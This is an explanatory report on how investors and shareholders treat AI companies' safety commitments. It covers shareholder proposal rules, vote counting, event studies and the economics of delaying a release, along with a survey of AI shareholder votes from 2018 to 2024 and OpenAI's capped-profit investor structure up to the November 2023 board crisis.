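# How investors and shareholders treat AI safety commitments

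## What investors can do about AI safety, and how their response is measured

Companies that develop artificial intelligence depend on money from venture funds, other technology companies, pension funds, and members of the public who buy shares. Many of these companies have promised to test their systems before release, hold back products they think are dangerous, or publish what they know about the risks. Keeping these promises can cost money, much of it the investors'. Investors can support the company in keeping its promises, press it to move faster, or ignore the issue. A company that loses funding or share value every time it holds back a product will find it hard to keep doing so.

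Here, a safety commitment is a company's promise to limit, test, delay or disclose something about its AI for safety reasons. *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien, 2024) describes several, including the health insurer UnitedHealth Group's promise in 2024 to report on the ethical guidelines, limits and complaint procedures around its use of AI. Restraint means giving up near-term revenue or speed for safety, such as by pausing work, delaying a release or refusing a contract. Amazon did this in June 2020 when it barred police forces from using its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for a year. A report costs an insurer very little, so investors' approval of one is almost no evidence of how they would react if restraint lost the company a customer.

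A restraint discount is the amount by which restraint lowers a company's value below what it would otherwise have been. If restraint raises the value, the difference is a restraint premium. Nobody can observe what the company would otherwise have been worth, so every measure of the discount is indirect.

### Four ways to respond

Investors can sell a company's shares if they dislike a pause, or buy more if they like it. Trades in existing shares don't bring the company money or take any from it, so they affect it indirectly, through the share price. A lower price makes it more expensive to raise new money, buy other firms with shares and pay staff in stock. Some investors also trade on ESG ratings, which they buy from rating firms and which score a company's environmental, social and governance risks.

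Shareholders can also vote to elect directors and on shareholder proposals, which are resolutions that a shareholder puts on the company's ballot. These proposals are usually advisory and often ask for a report. How much a vote can achieve depends on who holds the votes. Several large technology firms have dual-class shares, where the founders' shares carry more votes than those sold to the public. According to a proponent's text, PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of the economic interest.

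A third option is private engagement, through letters and meetings with managers or directors. Often the investor files a shareholder proposal, then withdraws it before the vote once the company offers something in return. UnitedHealth made its promise this way. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, dropped its AI proposals at Comcast and Disney after both companies promised fuller disclosure. In 2021 proponents withdrew a record 49% of all environmental and social proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) now sees this bargaining as a flaw in the shareholder proposal system. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026) reports that the agency thinks proponents often file to strike a deal rather than to hold a vote.

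Engagement is hard to study because settlements between investors and companies are not listed in any central register. Their terms, and sometimes their existence, stay private. Engagement also skews the voting record. When a company agrees early, no vote is held, so most recorded votes are at companies that refused.

Finally, investors can negotiate the terms on which they fund a company. A private company raises money by selling new shares to a fairly small group of investors, who bargain with it over control as well as price. They may ask for board seats or vetoes, or accept limits on their own power. For example, directors of a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees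 have no financial stake in the company and have the power to choose directors. An investor who pays a high price for shares on such terms evidently tolerates them, but may be buying for a stake in a fast-growing business rather than out of approval for the terms.

### How a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot

Most shareholders of a large company never attend its annual meeting. They vote by proxy, authorising someone else to cast their votes, after the company has sent them a proxy statement that describes the items on the ballot. A proposal that does not appear in that document almost never comes to a vote, as the SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw pointed out in her *Statement On Staff Legal Bulletin 14M* (2025). Rule 14a-8 is the US securities rule that sets when a company must print a shareholder's proposal there. The text of the rule, the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, lays down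 roughly these steps:

1. The shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. Small holders cannot pool their shares to reach a threshold.
2. The shareholder sends the company one proposal of at most 500 words, supporting argument included, and offers times for a meeting. For a regular annual meeting, it must arrive at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement.
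3. The company has 14 days to point out any defect in the paperwork, and the shareholder has another 14 to correct it.
4. The company prints the proposal, negotiates its withdrawal, or tries to leave it off. To leave it off, the company must give the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before filing the final proxy statement, and the burden lies on the company to show that it may.
5. If the proposal goes in, the board can print its own argument against it. The shareholder or a representative then presents the proposal at the meeting, and shareholders vote.

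In 2025 about 60% of submitted proposals got as far as a vote, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026).

The rule lets a company exclude a shareholder proposal on 13 grounds, besides faults of eligibility and procedure. The most important for AI is that the proposal concerns "ordinary business operations", since a company can reasonably object to shareholders voting on its choice of software. In 1976 the SEC made an exception for proposals that raise significant policy issues, and proposals on AI have had to fit within it. Apple and Disney both argued in 2024 that a request for a report on their use of AI was ordinary business, but SEC staff disagreed.

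Each of those companies had made a no-action request, which asks SEC staff to agree not to object if the company leaves a proposal off the ballot. The staff's answers were not binding, and only a court could settle the matter, but companies and shareholders mostly treated the answers as final. Haynes Boone's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Reviews* (2026) explains that the staff stopped answering these requests in August 2026. A month later, the SEC proposed abolishing the rule.

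Even a proposal that wins a majority rarely binds the company. State law gives a company's board the power to manage it, so a resolution ordering the board to delay an AI model would usually be improper. A resolution asking the board to consider a delay, or to report on the risks, has traditionally been acceptable. Shareholders can pass some binding changes to a company's bylaws, but the Congressional Research Service cites some estimates that about 98% of proposals are only requests.

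Directors still have reason to listen, because they need votes to keep their seats. Since 2000 the advisory firm Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) has generally recommended withholding votes from directors who ignore a proposal that won a majority. Its competitor Glass Lewis expects at least some response from the board once support passes 30%. Boards sometimes seem to respond to far less support. In 1970 activists put two proposals on social responsibility to General Motors, and each got under 3% of the vote. Within months the company had appointed its first African-American director and set up board committees on its environmental and social efforts. It is hard to say whether the vote or the publicity around it influenced the board.

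### Proxy advisers and material risk

ISS and Glass Lewis are proxy advisers, firms that recommend to institutional investors how to vote. The US Justice Department puts their combined market share at more than 90%, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026). A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies faces far more ballot items than its staff can study, so it buys research and often votes by a standing policy. The SEC encouraged this in 2003 when it told fund managers that they could deal with conflicts of interest by voting on a pre-set policy based on an independent firm's recommendations.

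Glass Lewis and ISS have both tended to favour disclosure on AI. Cavé and colleagues found that Glass Lewis supported 17 of 20 AI proposals that went to a vote in 2023 and the first half of 2024. It opposed one at Microsoft because it thought the company had already disclosed enough about misinformation, and ISS agreed. It also opposed a proposal for a new board committee at Amazon. Cavé and colleagues suggest that this request could look too prescriptive.

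A vote total therefore reflects the advisers' policies as well as the owners' opinions, and it can change when only the policies have changed. For 2026, ISS replaced its presumption in favour of proposals on human rights and several other social and environmental subjects with case-by-case judgement, according to EIN Presswire's *Key Considerations for the 2026 Proxy Season*. Many AI proposals take the form of human rights proposals. SEC guidance of December 2026 allows a fund manager and its client to agree not to vote at all, or to copy the wider result, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). This may make future totals even harder to interpret, because copied votes add to the total without adding information.

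Proxy advisers and boards often argue over whether a risk is "material". In US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding how to vote or whether to trade. The Supreme Court set that test for votes in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and extended it to trading in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). In *Basic*, the Court told judges to consider both the probability and the size of events that may never happen. Under this test, a small chance of an accident that would ruin an AI company can be material, while a trivial fine is not, even if it is nearly certain.

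The materiality test concerns what matters to a company's investors. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that it affects the company through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. The SEC (2026) relied on this concept in May when it proposed withdrawing its climate disclosure rules, calling materiality the "North Star" for what companies must disclose.

### Counting the votes that founders do not control

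At a company like Meta the published result says little about what outside shareholders want. Analysts therefore work out independent support, the share of votes for a proposal after removing those of founders and insiders:

independent support = votes for ÷ votes not held by insiders

Using this formula means assuming that every insider voted against the proposal and that every shareholder voted. For example, suppose a proposal at Meta wins 20% of all votes. Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes and everyone else holds 39%, so independent support is 20 ÷ 39, or 51%.

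Either assumption can be wrong. If a fifth of the outside votes are not cast, outsiders cast about 31 votes for every 61 of Zuckerberg's. Support from 20% of all votes cast then equals 59% of the outside votes cast, which is more than the simple formula gives. If some insiders voted in favour, the formula overstates outside support.

The choice of whom to call an insider can matter even more. The digital rights group Access Now gives three figures for support in one Alphabet vote, on a human rights assessment of Google's plans for cloud centres: 17.06% of all votes, 48.97% excluding company executives, and 57.60% also excluding Larry Page, the former chief executive. Campaigners usually publish these figures, and they have a reason to prefer a count that shows a majority. Open MIC's press release *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) reports that a proposal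 on AI and misinformation at Meta received 56.3% of the independent vote. That count excludes the founders' super-voting shares and "a small group of corporate insiders". A reader would need to know who belongs to that group to check the figure.

Founders' votes can also help a company exclude repeat proposals under Rule 14a-8. A company can exclude a proposal on a subject that shareholders have recently voted on if support in the last vote was below 5% after one vote, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. These thresholds apply to all votes cast, including the founders'. At Meta, where the founder's 61% of the votes count against a proposal from the start, a third attempt needs about 64% of the outside votes (25 ÷ 39) to remain eligible for resubmission.

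In the 23 AI proposals that Cavé and colleagues collected, shareholders asked for reports 21 times and for changes in board oversight twice. They did not ask any company to delay or give up anything. High support for such proposals is good evidence that investors want information about AI risks, but only weak evidence that they would accept restraint.

### Reading a share price

Share prices look like a more direct test, since they fall when investors expect a company to earn less. The standard method is the event study. A researcher first estimates how a stock usually moves with the market, often from about a year of daily returns before the event. The abnormal return is the stock's return on a given day minus the return that this usual relation would predict:

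abnormal return = return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the stock moves with the market, and α is the stock's average return on a day when the market is flat. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a window of a few days around the news. In a hypothetical example, a company announces a pause and its stock falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%. If β is 1.5 and α is zero, the market accounts for a fall of 1.5%, and the abnormal return is −2.5%.

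This works tolerably well for news about one company, such as a change of chief executive, but badly when the news moves the whole AI sector. Suppose investors take one company's pause as a sign that all AI development will slow down, and every AI stock falls 5%. If AI stocks make up 40% of the index and nothing else moves, the index falls 2%, and the formula predicts a 3% fall for our company. The abnormal return is then only −2%, even though the news caused the whole 5% fall, because the news also lowered the index used to make the prediction.

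Changing the benchmark does not really solve this. The abnormal return is −5% relative to companies outside AI, but that figure combines the cost of the company's own restraint with fears about the whole sector. The abnormal return is zero relative to other AI companies. The same prices support all three answers, so a researcher has to decide which comparison fits the question before looking at the result.

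Ordinary price noise can also hide the effect of a pause. If the stock's abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day (again an invented figure), it varies by about 3.5% over three days, and a researcher would want a move of nearly 7% before ruling out chance. A real loss of 3% would not stand out. Pooling many events would help, but AI companies have not paused often. A pause also tends to come with news of whatever went wrong, so the price reflects both the accident and the response. A flat price could mean that investors ignored the pause, expected it, or thought its costs and benefits cancelled out. Companies without listed shares have no daily price to study.

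### When a delay pays its owners

An investor's other holdings partly determine whether they should welcome restraint on purely financial grounds. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a lab is worth $1,000bn. Delaying its next model would cost 3% of that value, or $30bn. A disaster caused by the model would cost 60%, or $600bn. For someone who owns shares in this lab and nothing else, the delay pays only if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 5 percentage points (30 ÷ 600). The size of the holding doesn't matter, because the cost and the benefit both scale with it.

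A diversified owner, such as a pension or index fund, holds most of the market and so also bears the harm one company does to others. In this example, the fund has $10bn in the lab and $200bn elsewhere, and the disaster would destroy 5% of the $200bn. The delay costs the fund 3% of $10bn, or $0.3bn. The disaster would cost it $6bn on the lab and $10bn on everything else. The break-even point is 0.3 ÷ 16, or about 1.9 percentage points.

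So the two owners, both calculating correctly, disagree about any delay that cuts the risk by between 1.9 and 5 points. If the cut is 3 points, the delay leaves the diversified fund $180m better off on average and the lab's single-company owners $12bn worse off between them. The fund may still be outvoted. UAO Research (2026), which calls diversified owners "universal owners", notes that at founder-controlled companies such an owner can vote all its shares and still lose every contested item.

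The example overstates the diversified owner's case for delay in at least one way, because it ignores the possibility that the other companies in the portfolio are waiting for the lab's product. If the delay also cost them a quarter of one percent, or $0.5bn, the fund's break-even point would rise to 5 percentage points and the disagreement would disappear. Nobody can measure a change of two or three points in the chance of an unprecedented disaster. The calculation also leaves out people who own no shares, and it doesn't work for a disaster that kills everyone, because no portfolio would then have any value.

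The largest omission is business lost to rivals. The 3% cost applies only if customers wait. If they leave for a competitor and the lab loses 15% of its value instead, the delay must cut risk by 25 points to pay off for investors who own only that lab. A diversified owner loses less, since it probably owns shares in the competitor as well. But the competitor may release something just as dangerous. If the delay cuts the chance of a disaster from the lab's own model by 4 points, and a rival hurrying to fill the gap adds 3, the overall risk falls by one point, which is too little to justify the delay even for the diversified fund. The fund would do better if every lab slowed down together, but a vote at one company cannot bring that about.

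## The first shareholder proposals on AI risk, 2018 to 2024

Amazon's shareholders voted in May 2019 on whether the company should restrict sales of Rekognition, facial recognition software it offered to police forces and many other customers. A proposal from a Catholic order and four co-filers asked the board to "prohibit sales of facial recognition technology to government agencies", according to the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood's *Shareholder Rebuttal to Amazon.com, Inc* (2019). The board could lift the ban if it found, on independent evidence, that the technology did not contribute to violations of civil and human rights. The investor John Harrington filed a milder proposal for an independent study of Rekognition's dangers to privacy and civil rights, its sale to foreign governments and its financial risks.

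### Facial recognition at Amazon

Amazon asked SEC staff to let it leave both proposals off the ballot. According to Nelson (2019), in *Amazon must allow proposals on facial recognition technology and hate speech*, the company argued that Rekognition was only one of 165 services in its cloud division, and fell below the 5% of sales, earnings and assets that Rule 14a-8 uses to decide whether a subject is significant to a company. It said the matter was ordinary business because any misuse was only potential, and customers who misused the software would be breaking their agreement with Amazon. Amazon also claimed that Harrington's proposal duplicated the other one. The proponents replied that distrust of Rekognition could spread to products such as Alexa, and that asking Amazon to stop sales was different from asking it for information.

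SEC staff rejected all of Amazon's arguments. Amazon asked them to reconsider, arguing in part that Congress should decide policy on facial recognition. The staff refused in a letter of 3 April and declined to refer the question to the commissioners (SEC, 2019).

Two broader proposals at Amazon didn't reach a vote. In March 2018 the SEC (2018) let the company omit an AFL-CIO request for a report on the risks from public debate about its growth and effect on society. A year later a family trust asked Amazon for a board committee on "societal risk", citing racial and gender bias in Rekognition as one example. The SEC (2019) let Amazon omit that proposal too, because it didn't seem to focus on an issue beyond ordinary business. Shareholders could therefore vote in 2019 on one controversial AI product at Amazon, but not on how the board oversaw the social effects of all its products.

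According to vote counts GeekWire published from Amazon's filing, the proposed sales ban got 8.3 million votes (2.5%, excluding abstentions) and the proposed study got 94.2 million (28.2%). Jeff Bezos's stake doesn't explain the difference. He held about 16% of the shares, or roughly 80 million votes. If he opposed both proposals, support among everyone else was about 3% for the ban and 37% for the study. At least nine in ten of the votes for the study came from shares that did not back the ban.

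Of the proposals in these years, the Rekognition ban came closest to a shareholder vote on restraint. Its proponents told shareholders that the risks of selling Rekognition outweighed any benefit of being first to market, and they described the ban as a pause to assess risk. The two votes show that support for investigating an AI product can almost disappear when the proposal would also stop sales. But the result of the vote on the ban doesn't show that 97% of outside shareholders wanted police forces to have the software. Many institutional investors dislike proposals that tell managers what to sell, whatever the product, and some may have thought that a study should come first.

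### Committees and principles at Alphabet

In 2019, shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, voted on a nearly identical proposal for a societal risk committee. Its independent directors would review the possible social consequences of Alphabet's products and advise on strategy. In its proxy statement, Alphabet (2019) replied that the board and its existing committees already considered these risks. It also pointed to Google's AI Principles, public commitments from 2018 that include building and testing AI for safety. Alphabet argued that Google had a formal process for reviewing new projects against these principles, so another committee would duplicate existing work. Shareholders voted the proposal down, as CRN's *Google Shareholders Reject Proposal To Break Up Company* reported.

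A year later other investors asked Alphabet for a board committee on human rights risks. ICCR's *Human Rights Risk Committee of the Board* contains their argument that Alphabet's oversight was piecemeal, with the audit committee responsible for data privacy but nobody looking at human rights as a whole. The proposal won 16.3% of votes for and against, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2020). A separate proposal to nominate a human rights or civil rights expert to the board won 9.0%. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held about 51% of the votes, so the committee proposal probably won at least a third of the remaining votes (16.3 ÷ 49).

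Trillium Asset Management, a socially responsible investment firm, proposed that Alphabet disclose more about its algorithms, including their error rates and how they target advertisements. By Trillium's count, the proposal won 19% of all votes and 56% of outside shareholders' votes in 2022, then 17% of all votes in 2023.

In 2024 Trillium filed a proposal about Alphabet's AI Principles themselves. *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024) argues that Alphabet had not carried out the principles successfully, and cites press reports about a Google project to have generative AI perform at least 21 kinds of personal and professional task. Trillium asked the board to make its audit committee responsible for the "comprehensive and complete implementation" of the principles, which the board had used in 2019 to argue that it needed no new committee. The request seems modest, since it asked Alphabet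 to keep a safety commitment it had already made. The proposal got 7.40% of the vote, according to PRI, an investor network that keeps a database of such votes, which was less than half the support for Trillium's request for information.

### Misinformation at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet

Proposals on generative AI, which produces text, images or audio, reached the ballot in December 2023. Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, asked Microsoft to report on the risks of misinformation that its AI might create or spread. Krist Novoselic, a Microsoft shareholder and former bassist of Nirvana, presented the proposal and accused the company of putting short-term profit ahead of safeguards. The proposal won 21% of the vote, according to Goldman's *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (2024). The proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis had opposed it because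 they were satisfied with Microsoft's existing disclosures.

Arjuna and the campaign group Open MIC took similar proposals to Meta and Alphabet in 2024. They asked each company to report annually on the risks to its operations, its finances and "public welfare", how it would address them, and how it would measure success. Neither board disputed that AI could spread misinformation. Meta's board called the report unnecessary, citing the company's "five pillars of Responsible AI" and its spending on safety and security. Alphabet's board replied that the company already tested its models before launch and reported publicly on its work.

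Both proposals won 17% of all votes, according to *AI-focused investor demands make broad debut in 2024* (Carney, 2024). Open MIC put support at 56.3% of the independent vote at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet. The majority at Meta depends heavily on how the votes are counted. If Mark Zuckerberg held 61% of the votes and every other shareholder voted, 17% of the total would equal 44% of the outside vote (17 ÷ 39). For that figure to reach 56.3% without leaving out any other insiders, about a third of the outside votes must have gone uncast. Outside support was clearly substantial on any of these counts, but it's less clear that most outside shareholders wanted the report. By Open MIC's count, much larger shares of the independent vote, 84% at Meta and 81% at Alphabet, backed giving every share one vote.

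### The SEC's decision on Apple

The AFL-CIO's index funds instead asked companies about their own use of AI. Their proposal at Apple, filed in September 2023, asked the company to prepare "a transparency report on the company's use of Artificial Intelligence" in its operations and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. *AI Proxy Wars* (Rinkerman, 2025) lists the concerns in the supporting statement, which included discrimination in personnel decisions, mass layoffs, privacy violations, and fake media that could mislead voters. The funds also objected to companies training AI on copyrighted work or performers' likenesses without consent.

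Apple asked SEC staff in October to let it omit the proposal. It argued that its choice of technology, its general ethical standards and its management of staff were all ordinary business, and that such a broad request raised no significant social issue. It also accused the funds of micromanagement, arguing that a report on every use of AI at Apple would be too detailed for shareholders to assess without close knowledge of its operations. Disney made much the same case against a similar proposal and described AI as simply the latest advance in workforce technology. On 3 January 2024, the staff told both companies that the proposals went beyond ordinary business and did not seek to micromanage (Tonkovic, 2024). The SEC (2024) gave Paramount the same answer about a proposal from New York City's pension funds.

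These decisions opened the ballot to questions about AI in general. The 2019 proposals that got past the SEC concerned one product with a documented record of errors, while Apple had to print a request that covered its whole business. Part of the change probably came from the SEC rather than from AI. Rinkerman, who is critical of the proposals, describes an arguable trend under the Biden administration towards accepting that a broad social issue could override the ordinary business exclusion. In February 2025 the staff returned to asking whether an issue was significant for the particular company. Technology companies had also lost most of their earlier challenges. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together filed 28 challenges with the SEC in 2022 and six in 2023, according to Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023).

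### The votes at Apple and Netflix

Apple's board recommended a vote against the proposal, as did every other board whose company put an AI proposal to a vote in 2023 or the first half of 2024. Cavé and colleagues found that these boards usually cited their existing policies and the danger of revealing strategic information. Glass Lewis recommended voting for the proposal at Apple. The proposal won 37.53% of the vote in February 2024, according to PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*.

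The AFL-CIO funds' June proposal at Netflix asked for the report and the guidelines, and also for an account of the board's role in overseeing AI. Their argument was commercial as well as social. Hollywood's writers and actors had gone on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and the funds suggested that ethical guidelines could help Netflix avoid further labour disputes and lawsuits.

Netflix's board called the proposal vague because it defined neither AI nor the parts of the business that the report should cover. The board also warned that such a broad report might expose confidential research and strategy. It told shareholders that Netflix already had guidelines for certain AI tools and that its chief technology officer regularly briefed directors. Glass Lewis again supported the proposal, which won 43.3% of votes, according to Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among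 Netflix shareholders* (2024). This was the closest any AI proposal in the period came to a majority.

Cavé and colleagues had ISS's recommendation for only seven of the AI proposals they studied, and ISS backed all of those except Microsoft's. Because both advisers tended to favour disclosure, a company that appeared to disclose little could expect to lose a large part of the vote. That may explain some of the gap between Netflix and Microsoft, though the strikes had also given Netflix's investors a recent and expensive example of what could go wrong.

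The Apple and Netflix results were exceptional. Carney puts average support for ten AI proposals in the first half of 2024 at 19.6%, and support for many of them fell in later years. The Apple and Netflix proposals were also mainly about the companies as employers and users of AI, and neither was about whether a company had tested a powerful model properly before releasing it.

### Why reports drew more votes than committees

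The table gives the share of votes for each proposal. The figures for Amazon, and for Alphabet up to 2023, leave out abstentions. Alphabet's 2023 counts come from its *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023).

| Meeting | What shareholders asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2019 | Halt to government sales of facial recognition unless the board clears it | 2.5% |
| Amazon, 2019 | Independent study of Rekognition | 28.2% |
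| Alphabet, 2020 | Board committee on human rights risks | 16.3% |
| Alphabet, 2020 | Human rights or civil rights expert on the board | 9.0% |
| Alphabet, 2023 | Disclosures about algorithms | 17.0% |
| Alphabet, 2023 | Review of the audit committee's performance | 8.4% |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | 21% |
| Apple, 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Netflix, 2024 | Report on AI use, guidelines and board oversight | 43.3% |
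| Meta, 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 17% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 17% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Audit committee responsibility for the AI Principles | 7.4% |

Companies differ in who owns them and how much they already disclose, so the fairest comparisons are between proposals at the same meeting. At Alphabet in 2024, the request for a report on misinformation won more than twice as much support as the proposal to change the audit committee's role. In 2023, the request for disclosures about algorithms won about twice as much support as the request for an independent review of the audit committee's performance, although the review would not have changed the committee's role. Cavé and colleagues think most investors find requests to change directors' responsibilities too prescriptive. Glass Lewis supported most disclosure requests and opposed a new AI committee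 at Amazon in 2024, which would have widened the gap. Amazon had argued that its whole board should oversee AI because it was spreading through so many of the company's products.

Voting for a report also carries little risk for an investor. The AFL-CIO's proposal let Apple leave out anything proprietary, legally privileged or covered by a contract. Rinkerman points out that this exemption greatly limits what such a report would have to reveal, since many details of how a company uses AI are trade secrets. An investor could therefore support the proposal without expecting it to slow any product or give competitors useful information.

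One exception to the pattern is a 2020 proposal for a human rights committee at Alphabet, which won 16.3% of the vote, more than proposals at the same meeting for reports on takedown requests (11.4%) and sustainability metrics (13.1%). Investors were apparently willing to support a new committee if they cared enough about its subject or doubted that existing committees were covering it. The evidence that investors are less willing to support restrictions on sales is stronger, because the gap at Amazon was so large, but it comes from a single vote.

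### The harms that proposals named

Bias and privacy dominated the early proposals. The Amazon filers worried that police would misidentify people of color and that governments would use Rekognition to track immigrants and activists. At Alphabet, the proponents of the 2019 committee cited false information, extremism and the vast amount of personal data the company held. Generative AI made misinformation a leading concern, particularly in 2024, when India and the United States both held elections.

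Unions also filed proposals about jobs. The Teamsters' fund asked the restaurant chain Chipotle how it would deal with the effects of automation on its workers, citing an estimate that AI could take over at least part of the work in up to 82% of restaurant jobs. Other shareholders filed proposals about discrimination in targeted advertising at Meta and Apple. The environmental group As You Sow asked Microsoft, in a proposal for its December 2024 meeting, about the risks of supplying AI tools for new oil and gas production.

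Shareholders do not appear to have voted in these years on a proposal about humans losing control of an AI system, or about someone using one to cause mass casualties. Cavé and colleagues sort their 23 proposals into subjects such as human rights, misinformation, the workforce and board oversight, and neither danger is among them. The proposals at Amazon and Alphabet between 2018 and 2020 did not cover them either. Carney writes that supporters of the Meta and Alphabet proposals accused the companies of neglecting "existential risks", but the proposals were about misinformation. A thorough report on "public welfare" could have mentioned catastrophic misuse, but the request did not require it.

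The filers' interests probably explain much of this. Unions filed about jobs, religious investors about human rights, and socially responsible funds about misinformation and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders were talking publicly about extreme risks, had no public shareholders to file proposals. Proponents also had to persuade investors that a risk was material, which was easier with a recent strike or a wrongful identification than with a disaster that had never happened. The votes up to 2024 therefore don't show whether shareholders would have supported even a report on catastrophic risk.

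### What companies did afterwards

The clearest changes in company behaviour came from proposals that never reached a vote. When a proposal does go to a vote, its proponents often hope that a large minority in favour will change what the company does. Goldman notes that the proposals at Meta and Alphabet had little chance of passing but could still send management a message.

UnitedHealth is the best documented case. In March 2024 the Canadian shareholder group SHARE withdrew its proposal after the insurer promised to report in the next quarter on how it governed its use of AI. In May UnitedHealth published a sustainability report with a new section on AI. According to Cavé and colleagues, the section covered how the company used AI, who oversaw it, the principles it followed and an independent assessment of its programme. The timing and most of the contents match the promise, so SHARE's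 proposal very likely had some influence on what the company published. This doesn't show whether the proposal changed how UnitedHealth used AI.

Disney, like Comcast, promised the AFL-CIO fuller disclosure. The SEC had already refused to let Disney exclude the proposal, so the company had to choose between a deal and a vote. When the SEC ruled, Brandon Rees of the AFL-CIO told reporters that agreements with Apple and Disney would only bring them into line with what companies like Microsoft already disclosed, according to The Star's *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024). If he was right, this kind of pressure helps companies with poor disclosure catch up with the better ones but doesn't push the better ones to disclose more.

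The failed votes may have added to the pressure on Microsoft, Apple and Meta, but commitments to governments and product launches better explain what the companies later published. Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, five months after the vote on misinformation, but it had promised such a report in July 2023 as one of its voluntary commitments to the White House. Apple set out principles for responsible AI in June 2024, four months after its shareholders voted. The principles accompanied the launch of its own AI features and covered product design, while the AFL-CIO had asked about Apple's use of AI in running its business. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which were not in the shareholder proposal at Meta. The framework followed a pledge that Meta and other companies made to governments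 at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

Alphabet had promised pre-launch testing and public reporting before its 2024 vote, so later reports of the same kind would not be evidence that the vote changed anything. Open MIC says neither Alphabet nor Amazon contacted the proponents about any of the proposals it supported in 2023.

Amazon banned police use of Rekognition for one year starting in June 2020, a little over a year after a shareholder proposal for a wider ban on government sales won 2.5% of the vote. The vote was at most a small part of the reason, since the ban came during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when police use of the technology was under intense public criticism. Harrington's milder request for an independent study won much more support, reaching 40.69% at one later meeting, according to PRI's *Rekognition*. He filed it again in 2024, for the sixth year running,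 which suggests that Amazon had not commissioned the study.

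## OpenAI's investors, from the profit cap to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, postponed a planned stock market listing in 2026, so it has no public shareholders to vote on its safety commitments. Its investors have influenced it mainly through the terms of their funding. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

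### The capped-profit company

OpenAI (2019) called the new company "capped-profit", and the nonprofit's board controlled it. Every investor signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles, came first, even if this cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at one time, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to avoid a dangerous race by merging with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors then got nothing.

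The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so a $10m stake could return at most $1bn, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. If that stake earned $1.5bn, the investor would keep $1bn and the nonprofit would receive the other $500m. If it earned $400m, the investor would keep all of it. OpenAI negotiated each cap in advance and expected to set lower ones in later rounds. A later rule change would reportedly have raised the cap by 20% a year from 2025, doubling it in about four years.

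The company's operating agreement warned investors that they could lose everything and that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also said the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI staff and legal advocates who later opposed the restructuring, stresses that the agreement made the mission a legal duty that outranked profit.

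Investors still had good reasons to sign. The cap probably cost the first investors very little, since reaching it in ten years would take a return of about 58% a year. A speaker in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* described a 100-fold gain as "almost infinite return". OpenAI also thought some early backers shared its aims. These included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the nonprofit's board. A foundation can treat an investment as a donation more easily than a venture firm, which has its own backers to repay.

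Microsoft first invested $1bn, and its total had passed $13bn by 2024, according to The Fletcher School. It accepted a profit cap and had no seat on the nonprofit's board, but it got rights to use OpenAI's technology. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* suggests that this distance helped Microsoft by keeping it away from OpenAI's controversies and possible antitrust trouble.

By 2023 the structure had not stopped early investors from making enormous paper gains. Sacra estimates that Khosla's $50m, invested when OpenAI was worth $1bn, would be worth $4.3bn, or 86 times as much, at the $86bn valuation of a share sale planned for late 2023. The real multiple was probably lower, because the estimate ignores how Khosla's share shrank as OpenAI sold new stakes. But investors could now imagine reaching the cap, and the board had not yet used its powers against them.

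### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 17 November 2023. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", as reported in Runtime's *Microsoft doubles down on Sam Altman*. Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit company, other investors and employees another 49%, and the nonprofit 2%, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (2023). The investors had no vote on the decision. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he got no details about the reasons and thought the board was "sort of amateur city", according to Lopatto (2026).

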